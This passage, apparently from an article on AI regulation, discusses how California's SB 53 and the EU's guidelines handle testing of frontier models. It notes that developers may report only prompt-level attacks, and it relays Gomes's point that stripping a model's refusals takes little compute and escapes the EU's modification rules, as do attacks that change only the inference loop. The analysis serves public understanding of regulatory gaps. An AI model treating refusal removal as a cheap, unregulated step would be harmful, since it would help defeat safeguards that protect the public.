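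California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside assessors, and must summarise the results when they deploy a new frontier model. The law largely lets developers choose the tests, so a developer could comply by honestly reporting tests that only attacked the model through its prompt.

These duties fall mainly on the original developer. Under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the change is significant. Gomes points out that removing refusals takes far too little compute to qualify as significant, and an attacker who changes only the inference loop hasn't modified the model.
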